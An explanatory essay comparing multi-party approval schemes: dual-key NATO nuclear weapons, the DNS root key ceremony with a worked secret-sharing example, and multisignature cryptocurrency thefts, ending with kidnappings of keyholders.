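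The lock protects the veto only if the code is kept safe. Wiesner wrote that any level of command could hold the code, including the American custodian beside the weapon, who could then release the weapon as readily as before. But an ally able to overpower the custodian might still force him to give up the code. Keeping the code at a distant headquarters removes this weakness but makes the weapon depend on communications that an enemy could cut. Wiesner replied that a code could go wherever an order to fire could go. But in 1962 the inspectors noticed some confusion at the American headquarters in Europe about what the messages releasing the weapons meant.

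Installation went more slowly than Wiesner had planned. The Joint Committee, which had recommended electronic devices, grew worried about putting them in every weapon before anyone had experience using them. In March 1963 the National Security Council tried to speed up the work with its *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). But in 1974, when fighting broke out between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, the American defense secretary learned that many of the smaller nuclear weapons still had no locks, and that some of those countries' commanders wanted the weapons. Installation took two more years. For more than a decade after Kennedy's order, the American veto over some of these weapons still depended on guards and on the restraint of allies.

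### The host's veto

The locks strengthened only the American veto. The United States made them and held the codes, so a host that seized a weapon now needed American approval to use it. The locks did not require the United States to get the host's approval.

The host's veto rested on its control of the territory and the crews, which could be substantial. According to *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program*, Americans at a Jupiter site with a host-country crew could not reach the warheads unless that crew lowered the missile to the ground. But where Americans operated the weapons themselves, as they did at first in Turkey and at their own bases in Britain, the host had to rely mainly on a promise.

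Those promises varied. NATO guidelines adopted in Athens in 1962 required the United States to consult its allies about using nuclear weapons only if time permitted, according to the National Security Archive. Britain had a more specific understanding, but when a member of Parliament asked in 1980 whether other allies also had joint decision arrangements, the defence secretary, Francis Pym, replied that consultation procedures were confidential (Hansard, 1980). The National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I* reports that when the United States first sought to store nuclear weapons in West Germany and Italy, neither government asked when or how it might use them.

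A host's veto also covered only launches from its own soil. If Turkey had refused to launch its Jupiters, the United States could still have attacked the Soviet Union from submarines or from its own territory, whereas Turkey had no other nuclear weapons. The United States had more control over whether the scheme continued. It removed the Jupiters from Italy and Turkey in April 1963 as part of a secret deal with the Soviet Union to end the Cuban Missile Crisis.

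Engineers could probably have built a more equal scheme. Some of the early combination locks let two people each hold half the code, and one half could have gone to the host government. Kennedy's order did not require this, and American officials had little reason to want it. The Eisenhower administration had already resisted writing "joint possession" into law because it would limit American freedom of action.

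### Which jobs the alliance did

The alliance managed the appointment of approvers better than a sovereign's other two jobs. Bilateral agreements specified which governments had to approve, and each government chose its own officers, who had to authenticate an order from NATO's headquarters. Nobody outside the alliance had a say, although a launch from Turkey or Italy could have started a war that killed people in many other countries.

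Each government was separately responsible for enforcing the rule that both had to approve the use of a weapon. The United States eventually did so with locks, and the host did so with its troops and crews. The official who toured the bases in 1962 suggested that NATO could take on more of the enforcement by having allies help guard one another's weapons, so that no country's troops would be guarding weapons intended for their own use. Anyone colluding to seize a weapon would then have needed help from a second ally. But the guards would still have answered to governments that might take the host's side.

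Nobody had the job of punishing a government that fired without the other's approval. The United States could have withdrawn its warheads or its protection from an ally that broke the agreement, but after a nuclear launch that would have been too late. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no permissive action links. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles if anyone tried to launch them without the president's authorization. An official had described two quick ways to do it that spring: puncturing a missile's skin with rifle fire to release the fuel, or wrecking the equipment in the launch van with a grenade.

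## The internet's root key, held by volunteers from many countries

The internet's root key protects the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use to reach one another. Volunteers from several countries must approve the key's use, whereas dual-key missiles needed the approval of two governments. A non-profit body runs the scheme, with no state in command.

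DNS alone does little to stop forged answers. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), a forger can send people to a fake website, redirect their email or tamper with almost any other connection. An extension called DNSSEC adds digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a private key can make. The signatures form a chain in which the root zone, the directory at the top of DNS, authenticates the keys of domains such as .org, and .org authenticates the names below it. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, check the chain from the top.

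Huston explains in *Measuring the Root Zone KSK Keyroll* (2015) that a "working key" signs all the entries in each new version of the root zone except the list of keys. The root key signs that list once a quarter. The American company Verisign holds the working key.

An attacker who got a false signature from the root key could add their own working key to the list. They could then sign a false entry for .org, and use it to sign a false address for any .org name. The attacker would still have to deliver the forged answers, perhaps by controlling the victims' network, but the victims' resolvers would accept them as genuine.

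The non-profit body is ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses. Its affiliate PTI, which performs the technical functions known as IANA, manages the root zone under a contract from ICANN, according to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025). At first, in 2010, ICANN provided the key service on behalf of the US Department of Commerce, according to DNSSEC Deployment's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). No government directs ICANN now, but it is an American organisation and keeps the key at two American sites, so American courts could still issue orders to it.

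### Splitting a secret

Part of the scheme uses secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces so that any k of them can rebuild it, but fewer than k reveal nothing about it. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Its simplest form works because two points determine a straight line but one point does not.

Suppose that the secret is 7, and that any two of three people should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line

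f(x) = 7 + 3x (mod 11)

"Mod 11" means keeping only the remainder after division by 11, so every result is between 0 and 10. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, and the shares are its values at 1, 2 and 3:

| Holder | 7 + 3x | Share (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 10 | 10 |
| x = 2 | 13 | 2 |
| x = 3 | 16 | 5 |

Two holders at x₁ and x₂, with shares y₁ and y₂, recover the secret by computing

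secret = (x₂y₁ − x₁y₂) / (x₂ − x₁) (mod 11)

Holders 1 and 2 compute 2 × 10 − 1 × 2 = 18, which is 7 mod 11. Holders 2 and 3 compute 3 × 2 − 2 × 5 = −4, which is also 7 mod 11. Holders 1 and 3 compute 25/2. Mod 11, 25 is 3, and dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which is 1 mod 11. The result is 3 × 6 = 18, which is again 7.

Working alone, Holder 1 knows only that the line has the value 10 at x = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10; if it were 1, the slope would be 9; and each of the other nine possible secrets also matches exactly one slope. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, every secret remains equally likely, and no amount of computing power can narrow them down. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. A 5-of-7 scheme needs a curve with an x⁴ term, which takes five points to determine. Real keys also need a prime far larger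 than 11.

Secret sharing protects a key only while it is in pieces. Whoever rebuilds the key can copy it and reuse it without asking anyone. The dealer, who splits the key, also knows it from the start. Multisignatures and threshold signatures avoid both problems because nobody needs to hold a key that is sufficient by itself. The root key's operator relies instead on hardware that keeps the whole key away from people.

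### Seven officers at each site

The root key is kept inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that make signatures internally. They never connect to a network, and they can destroy the key if they detect tampering, according to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The modules are kept at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Each site stores everything needed to operate its modules.

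Each site has its own seven cryptographic officers, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module. Secret sharing splits the key that encrypts the backups among seven other people, the recovery key shareholders. Any five of them can rebuild this backup key but not the root key, so a thief with five shares would also need a backup from inside one of the sites. A module generates the backup key and exports it in pieces, so no person has to see the whole key to split it.

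The officers and shareholders are called trusted community representatives. IANA invites statements of interest from the internet community and excludes anyone directly affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* currently lists 21 people from 17 countries. No two officers at the same site come from the same country, so every activation currently involves people from at least three countries. The policy requires only that they come from separate organisations. The operator also runs the selection, so it has some influence over who oversees it.

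IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* explains that an officer's credential stays in a deposit box at the site, and she keeps the key to the box. Someone who threatened her at home would get only the metal key. All the smartcards have the same PIN, 11223344, which is printed in the policy. This resembles the eight zeros of the Minuteman dispute, but here nobody claims that the number provides security. The protection comes from locking up the cards and requiring three of them.

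### A key ceremony

The officers meet to use the root key at a formal event called a key ceremony. A month or two beforehand, Verisign, the requester in this scheme, prepares a file of the public keys it wants signed for the next calendar quarter, according to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023). Ceremony dates are public well in advance. Foley (2026), IANA's cryptographic key manager, announced in March that the next ceremony at El Segundo would be on August 12.

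An administrator runs the ceremony, and separate staff control the safes. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024) also provides for internal and external witnesses. ICANN and Verisign employees attend, along with outside auditors and occasionally guests.

The officers' keys open the deposit boxes, and three credentials go into the module one at a time. At least three officers must stay while the module is active. The participants check that the request came from Verisign, either by tracing it to the previous set of keys or by having Verisign's representatives vouch for it. The module then signs the list of keys. The policy forbids any other use of the root key, except to prove that the operator possesses it.

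Afterwards, IANA publishes the audit footage and the script, annotated with what happened. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*, which covers the August ceremony, also includes a certificate of destruction for parts from two old modules.

Public witnessing makes collusion harder. Three corrupt officers have enough credentials to activate a module, but to sign a false list during a ceremony, they would have to deceive or recruit the staff and auditors present. The film would also remain as evidence. A secret session would require access to the building and the safes, and would disturb the numbered, tamper-evident bags in which the operator seals its equipment.

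Witnesses cannot see inside the module, though. If a flaw in its design or in the signing software made it sign something other than what the screen showed, everyone present would miss it, which would be a common-cause failure. An attacker could also bypass the ceremony by taking control of Verisign's working key, which can sign a false entry for .org without any officer's help. A stolen working key would become useless within months once the officers stopped approving it, because each of the root key's signatures is valid for at most 21 days and normally none can expire more than 180 days ahead.

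### A stuck safe and a pandemic

In February 2020 ICANN could not open a safe at El Segundo, so it postponed a ceremony for a few days while locksmiths drilled into the safe. The delay did not harm users, because the ceremony was preparing signatures for the following quarter.

The drilling also showed that the operator can get past its own locks when it has to. The policy requires an emergency procedure for when too few representatives are available. The rule that three officers must approve therefore depends partly on the locks and partly on ICANN following its own rules while others watch. In April 2026 the operator treated maintenance of a safe as a ceremony, and IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* includes the annotated script and video of the ceremony.

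Soon after the safe got stuck, the COVID-19 pandemic caused a larger problem by stopping all the officers from travelling at the same time. According to an ICANN timeline published by NOG.fi, a Finnish network operators' group, representatives could not travel in 2020 or 2021, and normal face-to-face ceremonies returned in 2022. If each of seven officers independently had a 10% chance of being unable to attend, fewer than three would be available only about 0.02% of the time, but the pandemic affected them all together.

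ICANN says the pandemic forced "remote-only attendance" for a time. Officers watching from home had to rely on the operator's staff to open the boxes and insert the cards. They could still see what happened and object in public, but they had lost much of their physical power to stop it.

The operator also changed its rules in April 2020 so that it could make signatures further ahead in an emergency. The operator, Verisign and executives at both must approve this, and the operator must hold back the extra signatures until they fall within the usual 180 days. The extra signatures keep DNSSEC working if nobody can travel, but they give the officers fewer chances to refuse. A thief who stole them could do little without the working keys they approve.

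### The key replacement of October 2026

The operator replaces the root key from time to time because a key becomes more exposed to theft and to advances in code-breaking as it ages. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) puts the key's intended working life at five years. The first key was used for signing from 2010 to 2018 and the second until October 2026, about eight years each. According to NOG.fi's timeline, the second change was late because the pandemic interrupted ICANN's preparations for a change in 2021, and ICANN then abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the modules were nearing the end of their life.

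The operator generated another key in April 2024 and published it in the root zone in January 2025. The new key replaced the old one on October 11, 2026, as planned. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* confirms that the new key has been signing since that day.

Before the change, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the resolvers that send it data had adopted the new key. That figure excludes resolvers that send no data, which may be less well maintained. Four days after the change, ICANN announced that the switch had gone as planned but that it was assessing reports of affected systems, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS.

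The known faults were scattered. Domain Brief's German newsletter *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* cites one administrator who reported that older Ubuntu servers could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered. An ASUS router user said the router's software had only the old key. Anyone whose software lacked the new key lost access to genuine sites. The operator plans to revoke the old key in January 2027.

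### Why operators accept the key

ICANN cannot force anyone to use its key. In *Root Zone Trust Anchor Publication* (2025), the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, defines a trust anchor as a "configured" key. The root key has authority over a resolver only because the resolver's operator or software supplier set the resolver up to trust it.

Most operators probably accept the key without thinking about it. Software vendors often include it in their updates, and many resolvers adopt a replacement automatically if the old key has signed it and it stays in the root zone for 30 days. Operators also want a domain name to lead to the same place everywhere, so each has a reason to use the same root as the others. The ceremonies matter most to the vendors and engineers who might otherwise organise a move to another key. IANA says it invites outsiders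 to increase confidence and acceptance among internet users.

This acceptance replaces some of a sovereign's power to punish. The operator can dismiss staff who deliberately break its security rules, but the larger threat is that the people who run the world's resolvers could stop trusting its key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) provides for replacing a stolen key. If ICANN itself abused the key, resolver operators could remove it and turn off signature checking. Names would still work, but users would lose protection against forgery. Vendors could also distribute a key run by someone else. IANA's *Policies and Procedures* lists a plan for transferring the operator's role to a successor, but a hostile ICANN might not cooperate, and the vendors would have to agree on a replacement.

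All these responses depend on someone noticing the abuse. The 30-day wait makes it hard to introduce a false root key, because an attacker would have to keep control for over a month, as Hackaday points out. But a thief with the current root key could sign a false working key at once. If he used it against a few people on one network, perhaps nobody else would see the forged answers.

Refusing to accept a signature works as a check because the signature has no effect until other people's computers trust it. A pathogen can infect people whether or not they accept the decision to make it, so the parties approving that decision would need to control something the maker needs.

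### Approvers with little to judge

Nearly every request is routine, so the keyholders rarely face a difficult choice. They check that the equipment is sealed, that the request came from Verisign and that everyone follows the script. Like a launch crew, they authenticate an instruction without deciding whether it is wise. The scheme's record is therefore good evidence that volunteers can guard a key, but weak evidence that they could settle a disagreement over a request.

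ICANN handles disputed questions outside the volunteer system. When it proposed changing the root key's signature algorithm, it asked for public comments and received 12, ranging from broad support to technical concerns, according to ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026). Domain Brief reports that ICANN intends to go ahead with its proposal unchanged and generate a key of the new type in 2027.

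Changes to the root zone's contents also bypass the keyholders. PTI checks requests from the organisations that run top-level domains, and Verisign carries them out. In 2022 Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains, and ICANN's chief executive refused. If he had agreed, Verisign could have signed the altered zone with its working key without any officer opening a deposit box.

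## Multisignature wallets and the thefts that collected valid signatures

Few people would gain much from deceiving the officers who guard the root key, but anyone who obtains enough signatures from the approvers of a cryptocurrency transfer can take the money within minutes. Thieves have stolen billions of dollars this way since 2022. In the largest cases, the signatures were valid and the software that checked them worked as designed.

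### How a blockchain enforces a threshold

A blockchain is a shared record of who owns what. Many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy and check every change. To move money, the owner publishes an instruction signed with a private key, and each node tests the signature against the public key attached to the money. If the test fails, the node discards the instruction.

A multisignature wallet requires several signatures to move money. The people who set it up list the approvers' n public keys and choose k, the number of signatures required. On Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, such a wallet is usually a smart contract, a program that every node stores and runs. The program holds the money and counts the valid signatures on each instruction. If a 3-of-5 wallet receives an instruction with only two, the program refuses it on every honest node and the money stays where it is. A dishonest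 node can alter its own copy of the record, but the others will reject the change.

The rule applies to requesters in every country, and no court or police force takes part. It works because the money exists only as an entry in the shared record, so a thief cannot take it by bypassing that record. This comes close to achieving worldwide the complete mediation that Saltzer and Schroeder wanted inside one computer, though only for this kind of property.

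The people who run nodes can still change the rules if enough of them agree. In 2016 most of Ethereum's operators changed the record to undo a theft from an investment fund called The DAO. Those who objected continued the old record as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic. Such interventions are rare, partly because they show that a majority can override anyone's ownership.

By checking a signature, a node can verify that someone used the right key on a particular instruction, but not that the approver understood the instruction or was the one using the key.

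### Separate signatures and joint signatures

A threshold signature also requires k approvers, but they compute one signature together instead of each attaching their own, as in a multisignature. THORChain, a network for exchanging currencies between blockchains, describes how its own system does this. Each node holds a share of the private key, which never exists in full in any one place. The nodes exchange encrypted information over several rounds and combine the results into a valid signature.

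A small example shows how people can use a key that none of them has. In a Schnorr signature, one of the common types, the main calculation is

s = r + c × key (mod q)

Here r is a fresh random number, c is a number that depends on the message, and q is a large prime. The root key section split the secret 7 into the shares 10, 2 and 5, working mod 11. Holders 1 and 2 could rebuild it as 2 × 10 − 1 × 2, so share 1 has a weight of 2 and share 2 has a weight of −1. Suppose that c is 3 and that the two holders pick the random numbers 4 and 5:

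| | Calculation | Result (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Holder 1 | 4 + 3 × 2 × 10 = 64 | 9 |
| Holder 2 | 5 + 3 × (−1) × 2 = −1 | 10 |
| Sum of the two results | 9 + 10 = 19 | 8 |
| Someone with the whole key | (4 + 5) + 3 × 7 = 30 | 8 |

The holders produce the same signature as someone with the whole key, but neither calculates 7. Holder 2 can see that holder 1's result is 9, but can't work out holder 1's share from it without knowing the random number. In real systems the parties also create their shares together, so no dealer ever knows the key.

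Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news outlet, explains that Bitcoin, Ethereum and most other major blockchains use a signature scheme called ECDSA. Its formula divides by a secret random number, and division is harder to split among several people than addition. Joint ECDSA signing therefore needs more rounds of messages and more complicated software.

Multisignatures are easier to inspect than threshold signatures. Anyone can look up a wallet's threshold and see which keys approved a transfer, and each approver can sign with a different company's software. But every signature takes up space that the sender pays for, which makes very large groups expensive. A threshold signature costs the same whether three parties or a hundred produce it, and it works on blockchains with no multisignature feature. However, the blockchain records only one ordinary signature, which doesn't show who took part or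 whether the required number did.

### Five keys within one company's reach

The number of signatures a wallet's rule requires, k, is its nominal threshold. The wallet's effective threshold is the smallest number of separate people, companies, machines or programs that an attacker must corrupt to get k valid signatures. If one party controls m of the keys and every other key has an independent holder, the effective threshold is 1 + (k − m), or 1 if m is at least k.

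The Ronin theft of March 2022 shows how far the number of required approvals can exceed the number of parties an attacker must corrupt. Ronin is a blockchain built for the online game Axie Infinity. Players moved money to it through a bridge, which held their deposits on Ethereum and released them when five of nine validators approved. Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the validators, so an attacker would have had to corrupt Sky Mavis and one other party. But Axie DAO, a players' organisation that ran another validator, had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a busy period in late 2021. Nobody withdrew the permission, so corrupting Sky Mavis was enough. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* gives the loss as $624 million.

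Ronin responded by raising its threshold to eight of nine. If one company could still use five keys, an attacker would have needed to corrupt four organisations instead of one to steal the money. The change would also have let any two validators block every withdrawal. Keeping the 5-of-9 rule and giving the nine keys to nine independent organisations would have been better on both counts, since an attacker would have needed to corrupt five organisations to steal the money and five to block withdrawals.

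Rekt News compared Ronin with a later bridge, run by the exchange Hyperliquid, where four validators protected $2 billion. A researcher had noticed that someone was testing the bridge from wallets linked to North Korea. Four validators may be enough, but the amount of money each one protects gives a rough idea of what an attacker would spend to corrupt it.

KelpDAO lost about $292 million in April 2026 when one false confirmation released the money. KelpDAO issues a token that represents deposited ether, Ethereum's currency, and it used a bridge to move the token between blockchains. Only one verifier had to confirm that each transfer was genuine, so the nominal and effective thresholds were both one.

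### A routine transfer on the screen

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept a large amount of ether in a "cold" wallet. Its approvers held their keys on offline devices, and a transfer needed three signatures. In February 2025 the approvers signed what looked like a routine transfer to another of the exchange's wallets. The transaction actually replaced the program that controlled the cold wallet, giving control to a thief who took about $1.46 billion.

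Every signature was genuine, but none of the approvers had agreed to what happened. The wallet required three signatures, but a single false display was enough to deceive all the approvers because they had read the request through the same wallet software. Their signing devices added little protection, since such devices often show a complicated instruction only as a long string of characters. People in the industry call approving such a string "blind signing".

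The loss also shows why a change of control deserves more suspicion than a payment. An approver who signs away control of the wallet loses everything in it, rather than the amount of one fraudulent payment, and can no longer refuse transfers.

### Two signatures given in advance

In April 2026, an attacker stole about $285 million from Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain. Drift's wallet had five approvers. It had earlier required three of them to sign, with a delay before an approved action took effect, but by the time of the theft it required only two and had no delay. The attacker deceived two approvers into signing in advance and later used their approvals.

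Here the nominal and effective thresholds may both have been two, since the attacker had to deceive two people. Lowering the threshold from three to two made this much easier. Suppose an attacker tries to deceive all five approvers and has an independent 10% chance of succeeding with each. He gets at least two signatures 8.1% of the time but at least three only 0.86% of the time, so the lower threshold makes the theft nearly ten times as likely. The third approver would have added less protection if the same false story would convince everyone.

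Someone who signs in advance on Monday may have good reason to refuse by Friday, but whoever holds the signature can still use it. The holder can also use the delay to collect the other signatures. A signed instruction on Solana normally expires if nobody submits it within a couple of minutes, but Solana has an option that keeps it valid indefinitely. This helps approvers in different time zones, who can't all sign at once.

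### A hundred validators out of 150

Chainflip, an exchange that moves money between blockchains, had one of the highest thresholds in use. Its 150 validators shared a signing key, at least 100 had to take part in each signature, and the network replaced the key every three days. On November 21, 2026, an attacker emptied its Ethereum vault with a valid signature. The Block's *Chainflip's FLIP drops 34% after attacker drains $4.86 million from vault* (2026) reported that the theft took under ten minutes. The first estimates missed part of the loss. Two days after the theft, Chainflip's *Incident Report* (2026) put the total at about $12.6 million from its Bitcoin and Ethereum vaults.

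According to Chainflip, the attacker used key shares stolen from validators to produce the signatures outside the network. The validators' software never received a request, so no approver had a chance to refuse. Chainflip described its account as a short summary and promised to release further findings in stages.

The record on Ethereum fits that explanation. Each Chainflip withdrawal carries a number that normally goes up by one. Withdrawals at the time had numbers around 315,000, but the thief's had 39 digits. The Block reported a finding by the data firm Bitquery that the thief's signature was the only one of 299,677 since 2023 to break the sequence. The vault accepted the withdrawal anyway. Requiring the next number would not have helped much, because the thief could have looked it up, but such an unusual number could have set off an alarm.

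If the signing system worked as designed, the attacker needed at least 100 shares of a key that was less than two and a half days old. Breaking into 100 unrelated organisations that quickly would be very difficult. The attacker may have had lasting access to many validators, or found something that many of them shared, such as a hosting company or a software update. A flaw might also have made fewer than 100 shares sufficient. The attacker used stolen shares, but the effective threshold could have been anywhere from one to 100.

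A theft from THORChain six months earlier makes a shared weakness more plausible. On May 15, 2026, THORChain lost about $10 million from one vault. It concluded that someone had attacked the joint signing process by combining three small weaknesses. Blockworks traced the theft to one of the network's more than 100 nodes. The attack did not require the other nodes to be dishonest or careless, because they were all running the same flawed procedure.

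THORChain had already planned to replace that procedure, called GG20, with a newer one. One obstacle was that standard versions of the newer procedure could not identify any node that made a signing attempt fail, a feature THORChain wanted. In November 2025, THORChain hired a company to add this feature, but the network was still using GG20 when the theft took place.

### The Binance theft

The largest known theft of cryptocurrency took place on October 29, 2026, at Binance, the world's biggest exchange. Binance confirmed the theft the next day. Its *Security Incident Update* estimated the loss at $6.3 billion, said that an attacker had submitted unauthorized withdrawals, and reported no evidence that any private key had leaked. Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI blamed North Korea. North Korea denies responsibility.

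The thieves took much of the money through one unusual approval. Since May 2025, the owner of an ordinary Ethereum account has been able to authorize a program to act for the account, instead of signing each transfer. The Business Times' *Binance hackers weaponised feature that makes crypto wallets easier to use* describes how the thieves obtained a valid signature from a wallet that Binance used to pay customers' withdrawals. The signature gave the thieves' program permission to move the wallet's money, and three and a half minutes later the program took about $2.5 billion, including more than 60 kinds of token, in a single transaction.

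Binance then shut down withdrawals, but the permission was recorded on Ethereum and stayed in force. The thieves kept taking new deposits as they arrived in the wallet. In total, they used the permission to take about $3.6 billion.

Ethereum required only one signature to move funds from Binance's wallet, which made it a 1-of-1 scheme. Binance may have required several internal approvals before its systems would sign, but Ethereum's nodes could not enforce them, so thieves who could get those systems to sign needed nothing else. Probably no one read the instruction that authorized the theft, because a wallet that pays customers all day has to sign most requests automatically.

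| Theft | Loss | Nominal threshold | What the attacker had to corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, March 2022 | $624 million | 5 of 9 | One company |
| Bybit, February 2025 | $1.46 billion | 3 signatures | One shared display |
| Drift, April 2026 | $285 million | 2 of 5 | Two approvers |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | 1 of 1 | One verifier |
| THORChain, May 2026 | $10 million | Joint signing by many nodes | One node, using a flaw they all shared |
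| Binance, October 2026 | $6.3 billion | 1 signature | One signing system |
| Chainflip, November 2026 | $12.6 million | 100 of 150 | Unknown, between 1 and 100 |

The table lists only schemes that failed, so it can't show how often thresholds stop thieves. Many attackers presumably give up on wallets with independent approvers, and nobody reports those attempts. The amount a thief can steal also matters. If Chainflip's thief really had to corrupt 100 separate validators, each one yielded about $126,000, while Bybit's false display yielded more than 11,000 times as much.

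### Showing approvers what they sign

An independent display would have been the most direct protection for Bybit. The approver copies the raw instruction to a second device, which runs software from a different supplier and translates the instruction into plain words. It might show "replace the program that controls this wallet" where the first screen showed "send ether to our other wallet". The second device and the signing device each compute a fingerprint of the instruction, a short code that changes completely if anyone alters the instruction. If the fingerprints match, the approver knows that the translation describes what she is about to sign.

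This can work even if approvers are often careless. Suppose each of three approvers has an independent 50% chance of checking properly. At least one will notice a false instruction 87.5% of the time, and one refusal is enough if all three must sign. However, the requester must not be able to get around a refusal by telling a fourth approver that the third is on holiday. An approver who finds a mismatch therefore needs a way to warn the others or freeze the wallet.

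A better display would have helped less at Drift if the approvers had read the instruction correctly but believed a false story about its purpose. It would have made no difference at Chainflip, where the thief never asked the approvers for anything. For an automated wallet like Binance's, the equivalent of a better display is a rule that rejects certain kinds of instruction unless a person reviews them. A Binance spokesperson told Bloomberg, in a story carried by The Business Times, that the company now has stricter policies for handing control of a wallet to a program and a procedure for revoking such permissions in an emergency.

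### Making approved actions wait

Under an enforced delay, the wallet publishes an approved action and carries it out only after a fixed time, during which a designated party can cancel it. The delay works if it is longer than the time it takes to notice a problem and respond. By that test, even short delays would have helped in several of these cases. THORChain stopped trading and outgoing signatures within eight minutes, according to Blockworks, and Chainflip halted its exchange on the morning of the theft. At Binance, a one-hour wait before the new permission took effect would have given the company an hour to respond instead of three and a half minutes.

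A delay before withdrawals helps only if someone is watching for them. Nobody discovered the Ronin theft for six days, and then only because a user could not withdraw money. A two-day delay would have ended well before then, so it could have prevented the theft only if someone had noticed the announcement of a huge pending withdrawal.

The mechanism that releases the funds has to enforce the delay itself. If Chainflip's validators had agreed to hold large withdrawals for an hour, a thief who produced signatures outside their software would have bypassed the delay along with the software's other checks. A vault program that refused to pay out for an hour would have delayed the thief even if the signatures were valid. Changes to the delay or the signature threshold should also have to wait out the existing delay, because otherwise an attacker with enough signatures could remove it before taking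 the money.

The main objection to delaying transfers is that customers of an exchange expect their money within minutes, and a trader who has to wait two days may lose more than a theft would have cost her. Most wallets could avoid much of this problem by delaying only very large transfers and changes to who controls the wallet, which are rare and can do the most damage. Whoever has the power to cancel a transfer can also block legitimate ones, or demand payment to let them through.

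### Approvals that expire

An expiry date on signatures limits how long an attacker can keep one while he collects the others. Suppose he needs two signatures and has a 1% chance each day of deceiving each of five approvers, independently of the rest. If signatures last forever, he has a 94% chance of getting two within 100 days. If each signature expires after a day, he must deceive two approvers on the same day, and his chance falls to about 9%. An attacker who tells all five the same convincing story on the same day would get around most of this protection.

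Standing permissions need to expire even more than single approvals do. If Binance's permission had lapsed after ten minutes, the thieves would still have taken the first $2.5 billion, but they might not have been able to use it to take all of the later $1.1 billion. Chainflip replaced its key every three days, which was also a kind of expiry, since shares of an old key cannot be combined with shares of a new one. The Chainflip theft suggests that three days was too long, or that the attacker could collect new shares as quickly as the network issued them.

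Expiry also makes some legitimate requests fail. If approvers must all sign within an hour, one who is asleep or on a plane has the same effect as one who refuses. The period has to be long enough for honest approvers to respond, and an attacker gets at least that much time.

### Separate software for each approver

Having approvers use different software addresses the common-cause failures behind the Bybit and THORChain thefts. This is easiest with a multisignature, where each approver can use a different company's wallet. An attacker who falsifies one wallet's display then gets only one signature. If three approvers use three unrelated systems, the attacker must falsify three displays instead of one.

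Threshold signatures make this harder. Engineers can write several versions of the signing software, which protects against a mistake in any one version. But every participant must follow the same procedure for their messages to fit together, so a flaw in the procedure affects them all. Fireblocks, a wallet technology company, found flaws affecting three of the most popular procedures, including GG20. Blockworks reported that Fireblocks had identified 16 providers and software libraries with the problem. A customer who divided her money among several of those providers would have had less protection than she expected.

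One solution is to combine the two methods. Three organisations could each protect one key with a threshold signature among their own staff, using different procedures, and a multisignature wallet could require two of the three keys. An attacker who broke one procedure would get only one of the two signatures needed. This arrangement takes more work to run, and its complexity gives tired approvers more chances to make mistakes, but those drawbacks would be acceptable for a vault holding hundreds of millions of dollars.

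### After the money has gone

Blockchains enforce approval much better than they punish theft. Many networks require validators to deposit tokens that they lose if they misbehave. This may deter a validator from colluding, but it does not penalize an outsider who steals the validator's share. A threshold signature leaves no record of whose shares produced it, so it may be impossible to tell which validators to penalize. Deposits can also lose value after a theft, just when they are needed for penalties. Chainflip's token fell by about 34% after the theft, according to The Block, and any deposit made in that token lost value with it.

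The most effective response has come from companies that keep central control over their tokens. Circle and Tether, which issue digital dollars, can freeze them in a thief's account. The Block reported in *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) that Binance and its partners had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, roughly 45% of the loss, by November 3. Chainflip's thief moved the digital dollars too quickly for Circle or Tether to act.

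Otherwise, the victims have to rely on persuasion. The FBI urged exchanges and node operators to block the addresses it linked to the Binance theft. Chainflip offered its attacker a bounty for returning the money. Binance covered its customers' losses, and Chainflip's validators had voted to compensate users after a smaller theft in September. Compensation helps the victims but doesn't deter thieves. If the FBI is right about Binance, the thief is a government that no court can compel to return the money.

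## Kidnapped and bribed keyholders

The thieves in those cases stole keys or deceived the people who held them. Other criminals have beaten or threatened keyholders into paying. Cryptocurrency users call this a wrench attack, after a web comic about using a $5 wrench to get a password instead of breaking the encryption. The security engineer Jameson Lopp has listed 365 such attacks in 60 countries since 2014 (Comben 2026, *France Is World's Most Dangerous Place For Bitcoiners*). These attacks offer some evidence of what happens when someone tries to force an approval.

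### The kidnapping of David Balland

On January 21, 2025, kidnappers seized David Balland and his wife in central France and held them separately. Balland had co-founded Ledger, which makes devices for keeping cryptocurrency keys offline. The kidnappers demanded a ransom from another Ledger founder, according to Fortune (2025). ForkLog reports that they demanded €10 million, cut off one of Balland's fingers, and sent a video of it to his colleague Éric Larchevêque. Investigators let Larchevêque pay part of the ransom, which helped them locate the kidnappers. A police assault team freed Balland, and officers found his wife tied up in a vehicle. The authorities later recovered most of the money.

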